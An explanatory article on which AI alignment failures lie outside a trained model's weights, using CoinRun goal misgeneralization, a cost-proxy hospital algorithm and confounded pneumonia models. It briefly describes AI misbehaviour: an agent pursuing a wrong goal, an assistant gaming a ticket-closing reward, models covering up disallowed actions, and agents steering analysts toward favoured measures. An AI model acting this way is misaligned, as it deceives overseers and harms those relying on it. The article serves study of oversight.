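# Which alignment failures cannot be detected by inspecting the trained model alone

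## What it means to inspect a trained model, and when a failure lies outside it

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users want. Researchers call it an alignment failure when a system works capably toward something else. One way to look for such failures is to study what the model, the trained neural network at the centre of the system, computes internally. This research is called interpretability.

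Inspecting a trained model means examining its weights and its internal activity on chosen inputs, without its training or deployment records. People chose the data the model learned from, people or programs scored its answers during training, and an organisation deployed it for a particular job and particular users. A mistake at any of these points can cause a failure even if the model learned what it was trained to do, and even a perfect inspection would miss some of these failures.

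### How developers make and deploy a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine this computation. An algorithm sets the weights during training. Developers choose an objective (the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce), and the algorithm starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the objective. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

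Developers first pretrain the model on a vast amount of text to reduce its error in predicting the next token. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate example responses to prompts.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often combine several reward signals. For a programming task, the score may come from a training environment, which is a task with its tools and scoring code. The model edits a program, and the scoring code runs the tests. Tests like these can't score a letter for tact, so developers collect preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a rater preferred.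 They then train a second network, called a reward model, on this data to produce the score. Many models also reason in text before they answer, and reinforcement learning affects this text, called a chain of thought, too.

Training produces a file of weights. The developer's choices about how to instruct raters, score outputs and select training data all affect those weights, but the instructions, scoring code and list of data are kept in the developer's records, not in the file.

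When a model is deployed, an operator, typically a company building a product, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. The operator may also connect tools such as a search engine or a customer database, and users bring their own purposes. None of this has to change the model's weights. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). M stands for the weights, S for the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and C for the context, which includes the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight.

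### What an inspector can do in 2026

As text passes through the network, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers take as input. An inspector with full access can record and change these activations on any input.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in the model's activations. To build a probe for falsehood, an inspector records the activations on true and false statements, then fits a classifier to tell the two sets apart. A probe can detect only the concepts its maker chose to look for. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations, so a working probe does not prove that the network uses the concept.

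Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and people can often name them. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes the usual routine of Anthropic's interpretability team, which is to find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features are active in them, and follow up the important ones, such as features for distress or for awareness of an evaluation. The routine is laborious because even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording.

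As one remedy, the team tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In its example, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what an inspector wants to know.

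Other tools put activations into words. The Jacobian lens, refined in the October *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describe activations in sentences.

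An inspector can also trace a model's computation and intervene in it. Attribution graphs map which internal features contributed to later ones and to the output. Switching a component off, or adding something to the activations, tests whether that component matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used such interventions on individual neurons, the network's smallest units. One neuron in an open Llama model pushes the output toward the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what made the neuron fire had not mentioned John. In *Part 2* (2026), steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained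 on labelled examples.

Opinions differ on how much of a model people can understand with these methods, and they shifted in 2026. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is far more hopeful, estimating that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse units that people can describe concisely.

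*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This finding and the one it replies to can both be true, because knowing what most neurons do is not enough to know what 286,000 of them do together.

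The large laboratories have adopted nearer-term, and perhaps more modest, goals for interpretability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from a long-term programme of fully understanding models toward work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

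Some failures lie outside the model and would go unnoticed even if these gaps were closed. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. An inspector who had that ability in full could predict what the model would do with any input and still miss these failures.

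### Outer and inner misalignment

A standard way to sort alignment failures is by where the mismatch arises. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and the intended target, which is what the developers or users want the system to achieve or predict. For example, if a firm rewards a support assistant for every ticket it closes, and the assistant learns to close tickets without solving anyone's problem, the fault is in the objective, because training produced the behavior it rewarded.

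Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and what the model learned to pursue. It can occur even when the reward is faultless, because the reward does not determine what the model learns if another aim would have earned the same reward on every training example.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical difference between inner and outer misalignment. A model that learned the wrong goal from a good reward (inner misalignment) scores badly on that reward once conditions change, so running the original scoring code under new conditions can expose the failure. The same test doesn't detect outer misalignment, where the reward itself was badly chosen, because the model keeps scoring well on that reward while it misbehaves.

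A model's learned goal is somewhere in its weights, but to identify inner misalignment, an inspector must compare that goal with the training objective, which is in the training records. Some failures are neither inner nor outer misalignment, as when an operator gives a sound model instructions that make it unfit for its job.

### The same-weights test

A short argument shows when inspection cannot settle the matter:

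1. Inspection of the model yields facts about its weights, and about what those weights compute on inputs that the inspector chooses.
2. Two situations can involve exactly the same weights, and then inspection yields the same facts in both.
3. In one of the two situations the system is acceptable, and in the other it is a failure.
4. Therefore no examination of the weights alone can tell an inspector which situation holds.

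The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects it in a given case has to deny that the same weights are acceptable in one place and a failure in another. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two clinical systems that use an identical model. One passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second gives no recommendation until it has the missing facts. Vishwarupe and colleagues direct their argument at tests of a model's outputs, but it also applies to inspection because it relies only on the weights being identical.

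The same model behaviour can be safe in one context and harmful in another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email that urges its reader to click a link before a deadline. The text may read like an ordinary email. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never had access to when it wrote the email. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticises safety tests that use isolated prompts, because safety depends on who is using the system and for what purpose.

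An inspector who can choose the inputs can run the model with both system prompts from the clinical example and learn that it asks about allergies with one but not the other. But everything learned this way is conditional on the prompt, and inspecting the model can't show which prompt the hospital installed. The inspector also needs a reason to try these two prompts out of the endless number available, and that reason has to come from somewhere other than the weights.

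The same-weights test does not apply to outputs that are objectionable however they are used, because there is no acceptable situation to compare with the unacceptable one. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that some outputs are like this, and they name AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. A reply to their essay, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more broadly that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it. The test is compatible with that view, since it sorts failures case by case and does not determine in advance how many lie inside or outside the model.

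The evidence is mixed on how much a model's surroundings matter in practice. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in deployments with few resources, reports that the choice of model mattered far less in its data than how the firm configured the agent. But when Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models under four scaffolds, the scaffold designed to help users check answers raised one model to the top of the scale and left another unchanged. The weights therefore still matter a good deal, and an inspector who knew only the scaffolding would be no better off than one who knew only the model.

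### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to play well, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

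The agents could still dodge obstacles, so their failure was not a general loss of skill. They seemed to have learned to move right, which in training had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. A plain score can easily hide this failure by making it look like partial success. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since coins often lie on the way.

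Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their agent, which has an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates the remaining reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers say the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

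Next they made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and its estimate peaked just before it. But the actor had learned to move right, so the agent went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

Inspection can therefore show which cue the agent follows, at least in a network this small and with researchers who already suspected the answer. It cannot show whether coins will be elsewhere when the agent is used. Moving right works well in a game whose designer always leaves the coin at the end, but the same agent, with the same weights, fails in a game with scattered coins.

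Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by how an agent behaves in a new environment. An agent shows it if it earns low reward there and if, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here τ is the path the agent takes in that environment, p_agt is the probability of such a path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, and p_dev is its probability under a mixture of policies that seek no goal. The inequality distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no goal. Both conditions refer to the new environment, so the definition cannot be applied to a set of weights alone.

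Another of their experiments shows that even the new environment may not be enough to identify a failure. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. That is a failure if the developers meant the agent to reach lines, but not if they meant it to reach yellow things, and nothing in the agent or the maze shows which they meant.

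Reading the code that generates the levels would have caught the CoinRun problem before anyone moved a coin. This is a small example of a pipeline audit, a check of the data, reward signals, environments and code that produced a model. It would have shown that the coin is always at the end of the level, so training could not teach the agent the difference between the two. Finding out which one the agent had learned to pursue would still require inspecting the agent.

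The fix was also in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behavior. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that inspection cannot detect a failure may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

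The strongest claim is that the failure leaves no trace in the model. This holds for the clinical pair, where the careless and careful systems have identical weights. Rewriting a system prompt does not change the weights file. Activations recorded during the live conversations would show the prompt's effect, but those recordings are deployment records, which an inspector of the model does not have.

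A more modest claim is that the failure leaves a trace in the model, but nobody can recognise it as a fault without outside knowledge. The CoinRun agent is an example. Its network contains a preference for moving right, which the experiments with the permeable wall revealed. Better inspection tools would show this preference more clearly, but they would not settle whether it is a fault. Settling that requires knowing which levels the agent will face, or what the developers wanted. For a system that learns from labels or ratings, a label audit can supply the missing knowledge by checking whether they measure the intended target, and for whom.

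A failure may also leave a recognisable trace in the model, so that only its cause has to be found elsewhere. Interpretability can do the most in this case. Lindsey mentions models that tried to cover up disallowed actions, which hardly any operator would want. An inspector who finds the internal activity behind a cover-up can call it a fault with some confidence. To keep the fault out of the next model, developers will also need to find out why training produced it, which means examining the data, rewards and environments.

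Current tools may also miss a trace that is present and recognisable in principle. Researchers dispute how often this happens, and better tools could prevent it. A strong probe response in a failing system refutes the claim that the failure left no trace, but it does not refute the two weaker claims. Detection also depends heavily on what the inspector already knows. An inspector who has seen the plans for the new CoinRun levels will immediately recognise the agent's fault, while one who has only the weights will just see an agent that runs to the right.

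## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The CoinRun agent failed once researchers moved the coin, but an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care failed without any such change. It accurately predicted what its developer had trained it to predict, yet it passed over many of the sickest patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the failure to the choice to predict cost instead of illness.

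### How the algorithm picked patients

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce, and hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most, and they rely on software to find those patients. By industry estimates, they apply such software to roughly 200 million people a year.

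The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately excluded race. The algorithm used these data to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

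The algorithm was meant to predict need for care, which claims databases don't record. Its developers instead used total spending as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that replaces the intended target in training. Spending was already in the database, and sicker people generally cost more to treat. This choice was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

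### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, which outside researchers rarely get. They could also link each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills.

The researchers counted each patient's chronic conditions that were active in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

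The researchers ran a simulation to see how much this affected places in the programme. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction, so 46.5% shows the size of the gap and isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

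Black patients in the sample were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. An auditor who overlooked this difference might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, and their average costs were higher ($8,442 against $7,540).

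The doctors who made the final enrollment decisions did little to correct the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

### Why a perfect cost predictor ranks patients wrongly

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The algorithm's scores were roughly calibrated for the next year's cost. At the median score, that cost averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The same scores were not calibrated for the number of chronic conditions.

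Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. The possible causes they discuss include difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health care system. They could not determine from their data how much each contributes, but any of them would lead patients to receive less care than they need.

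Suppose groups A and B are equally ill, but the health system spends $2,000 per condition on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the programme has room for two patients.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost, predicted and actual | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | $10,000 | 1 |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | 2 |
| B1 | 5 | $7,500 | 3 |
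| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | 4 (tied) |
| B2 | 4 | $6,000 | 4 (tied) |
| B3 | 3 | $4,500 | 6 |

The places should go to A1 and B1, who have five conditions each, but the predictor gives the places to A1 and A2. It also gives A3 and B2 the same score, although B2 is sicker. Checking the predictor against the bills would find no mistake.

More generally, if the health system spends s dollars per condition, a patient with h conditions costs c = s × h. A score of c corresponds to c / s conditions, so at equal scores a patient in group B has c / s_B − c / s_A more conditions than a patient in group A. At a score of $6,000, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1 condition. The gap does not depend on prediction error, so greater accuracy cannot shrink it. It also grows with the score, so it is largest among the patients competing for places.

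The example assumes that the predictor has enough information to tell who will receive less care. If it had only the number of conditions, its best prediction would be the average cost at each level of illness: $8,750 for five conditions, $7,000 for four and $5,250 for three. It would then predict cost less accurately but rank the patients correctly by illness. The hospital algorithm left out race, but it still had each patient's past costs, which reflect how much care that person usually gets.

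Later work supports the point that giving a model more inputs can make its decisions worse when the label is wrong. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula for models that score applications. The formula implies that a perfect predictor of a biased label inherits more of the bias when its inputs reveal more about group membership. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels did the most damage in datasets whose other features strongly indicated a person's group. In two datasets where those features were weak indicators, even the most biased labels made no significant difference to the fairness measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the hospital case to study how the choice of risk factors affects who is identified as needing care.

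### What an inspector would have found

An inspector with the weights and plenty of time would have found that the model predicted cost accurately. That was its training objective, so there was no sign of inner misalignment. Race was not an input. If the inspector had tested two invented patients with identical diagnoses but different past bills, the one with larger bills would probably have scored higher.

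That would have been a useful clue, but whether it points to a fault depends on the model's job. An insurer budgeting for next year needs this sensitivity to past spending and could use the same weights without any problem. To recognise it as a sign of outer misalignment, an inspector had to know from outside the model that a hospital was using the score to ration care, and that equally ill Black and white patients run up different bills. The second is a fact about American health care and can't be read off the weights of a model that never received anyone's race.

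Ordinary performance tests would have missed it too. Developers usually test a predictor on patients they held back from training, but the data for those patients uses the same label. If the label is cost, the test measures how well the model predicts cost. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations auditing their algorithms, that basic checks can be falsely reassuring for this reason. They recommend first writing down the "ideal target", what the algorithm should predict, next to the "actual target", the variable it does predict. In their worked example, the head of the team using the software can only say that it predicts "risk", and the auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that this means cost.

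### Need as a construct, cost as its measurement

Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, a construct. To measure one, they choose something observable and make assumptions about how the two are related. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms from computer systems come from treating the measurement as if it were the construct. In the hospital case, the construct was need for care, the measurement was cost, and the developer assumed that cost could stand in for need.

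Measurement error is often harmless. If a ruler reads slightly high one time and slightly low the next, averaging many readings will give the right height. But collecting more self-reported heights from dating websites would not fix a comparison between men and women, because the error depends on the group. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which both men and women exaggerated their heights, but men did so more often and by more. The error in using cost to measure need also depends on the group, so training on more patients would only have made the algorithm reproduce that error more precisely.

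Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Several of the tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe expose the problem with cost:

- **Content validity** asks whether the measurement covers the construct and leaves out other things. Cost reflects access to care as well as health.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether the measurement is picking up some other construct. Cost was related to race in a way that the patients' actual health did not justify.
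- **Predictive validity** asks whether the measurement predicts related facts that played no part in building it. At equal predicted cost, Black and white patients did not have equal health.

Another common test, convergent validity, compares a measurement with other measurements of the same construct. It helps only if those other measurements have been validated themselves. If the hospital had compared its algorithm with a competitor's, the two would probably have agreed, since both would have been predicting cost.

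A label audit therefore needs a measure of health from outside the training labels. The *Playbook* describes a chart for this that a hospital can draw from its own records. The auditor plots patients' scores on the horizontal axis and their average health on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, patients from different groups have different average needs at the same score. The auditor needs only the model's scores and the patients' records, not the model's weights.

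The second measurement can be biased as well. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnosis, and the *Playbook* acknowledges that this affects its count of chronic conditions. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a study of payments in the US public insurance programme for older people, notes that underdiagnosis in minority groups probably made its estimates of disparities too small. The gap of 4.8 against 3.8 conditions may be too small for the same reason. The blood tests matter because a laboratory value depends less on a doctor's judgement than a diagnosis does, although they too exist only for patients who sought care. Agreement among several imperfect measures is also harder to explain away than a result from one.

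### Training on other labels

If the label was the cause, changing only the label should change who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way, again without race, on a random two-thirds of their data. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

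| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate about cost but identified considerably more of the illness. All three labels are defensible, and the programme aimed partly to save money, so a hospital can't choose between them from the table alone. But the differences are large enough that somebody ought to make the choice deliberately.

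The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the cost label caused most of the excess.

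### Label checks since 2019

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from badly measured labels is harder to detect than other kinds, and the *Playbook* describes it as the most common kind its authors encountered. One of their cases concerned the Emergency Severity Index, which emergency departments use to decide who gets a rapid first assessment. The index depends partly on the resources a patient will probably consume, which vary with race and insurance. The auditors asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the critical conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The index had caught them much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

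Researchers have also tried to make such checks easier and more systematic. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before building the full model. On the claims data from the hospital case, AEquity identified the least biased of the three labels using only 1,024 patients. Outside medicine, *proxymate* (2026) describes a toolkit that Meta has used in six applications to check convenient outcome measures against the outcomes it cares about.

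*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for whether an algorithm predicts something other than what people intended. The auditor lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, and the test compares the algorithm's average prediction error, or loss, on each. The algorithm passes only if there is good evidence that its loss is higher on the unacceptable outcome than on every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. Coston stresses that failing to pass is inconclusive and that the test covers only one aspect of validity.

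The result also depends on which outcomes the auditor lists as acceptable and unacceptable, which requires a judgement about what the algorithm is for. The hospital algorithm would probably not have passed if the auditor had listed high cost as unacceptable and serious illness as acceptable. But an auditor who accepted high cost as a fair measure of need, as most of the industry did, and tested only for race might well have passed it.

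In practice, developers weigh that judgement against convenience. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what to predict. They considered validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required, and sometimes replaced a target because it was too hard to predict. Cost does well on most of these criteria, which helps to explain why so many developers chose it. The same concern arises when the label is a rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' text.

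AI systems now also influence which label an analyst picks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) mainly tested whether language models that write prediction code account for past treatment decisions that altered the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, the models often failed to do so. The paper also cites an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour particular outcome measures, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them selected the measure their agent favoured. A label audit that relies on the analyst's stated reasons could therefore end up checking the agent's preference against reasons that reflect the same preference.

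## A readable pneumonia model misled by how patients had been treated

A better label fixed most of the problem with the algorithm that predicted cost. The pneumonia models were trained to predict death, which hospitals record reliably and which was exactly what the developers wanted to predict. They still learned something dangerous, because doctors' earlier treatment decisions had affected who died.

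### The rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. With accurate predictions, hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

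The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The project also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment their risk is much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital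 care.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, since they were trained on the same data, although the researchers had not found it inside them. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about other patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them find the weight and change it.

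### A model that a doctor can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 factors, to see whether a readable model could also be accurate. Their model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve for one factor, such as age, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of factors, such as age and cancer. The training algorithm first fits the curves, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains. It kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to look through.

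The model predicts a patient's risk by adding a value from each graph to the baseline. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, close to the death rate in the data. Each additional point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C, for instance, adds at least one point.

The model was readable without losing much accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data.

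The asthma graph shows the old pattern of lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged, because each graph averages zero over the training patients. Retraining without asthma might work less well, because the new model could attribute part of the lower risk to related factors such as wheezing. A doctor who redraws the graph has to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, because the model doesn't contain that information.

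The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns that researchers had missed in the 1990s project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before editing the graphs. These findings support the earlier worry about unknown patterns in the neural networks.

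Inspection was therefore very useful here, but recognising the asthma graph as a fault also required medical knowledge. If asthma really protected people with pneumonia, the same graph would be correct, and a doctor who reversed it would put other patients at risk. Like the cost predictor, the unedited model could suit a different task, such as forecasting deaths under the hospital's current practice.

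### How good treatment hides a risk

A factor that raises the risk of death can appear to lower it. Suppose that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous with or without intensive care, and that doctors give intensive care to most patients with asthma but few others.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death with usual care | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 7% | 6% |
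| Share receiving intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Death rate in the records | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The last row averages the death rates under each treatment, weighted by the share of patients who received it: 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 20% = 8.3% for patients with asthma, and 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.6% for the others. A model without information about treatment will learn that asthma lowers the risk. In the readable model's units, it will subtract about 0.16 points for asthma, when it should add about 0.81 to predict deaths under usual care. If a hospital trusted the model and gave 1,000 patients with asthma usual care, about 200 would die instead of 83.

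This is confounding by treatment, in which the effect of patients' care gets mixed up with the effect of their condition. As with the cost label, testing on held-out patients or using a larger dataset would not expose the problem, because doctors treated those patients the same way.

With treatment records, an analyst could look separately at the patients with asthma who received usual care and find that 20% of them died. In real data, the death rate in that group would usually understate the danger, because doctors tend to withhold intensive care from the patients who look least ill. If doctors had sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, there would be no such group to examine. Randomly assigning care in a trial would settle the question, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

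### Outcomes that nobody recorded

To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know what would happen to each patient at home, but its records show this only for the patients whom doctors sent home. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this difficulty, which arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

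Selective labels make a new system hard to test as well as hard to train. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made small loans. When a model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid, but it had no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

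The resulting uncertainty has a simple formula. Count each loan to someone who defaults as a cost of 1, and each refusal of someone who would have repaid as a cost of ℓ. The difference in average cost between the model and the officers can then be pinned down only to a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses and model approves)

If the two mistakes count equally and the model would approve 10% of all applicants against the officers' judgement, the range is 0.2 wide. It runs from the case where everyone in that group defaults to the case where everyone repays. Repayment data from more approved borrowers would not narrow the range.

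Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a method called contraction, which can narrow this gap by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge, with similar cases, releases 80. An analyst can have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court. All 80 outcomes are on record, so the analyst can compare the result fairly with the stricter judge's. The method can't assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

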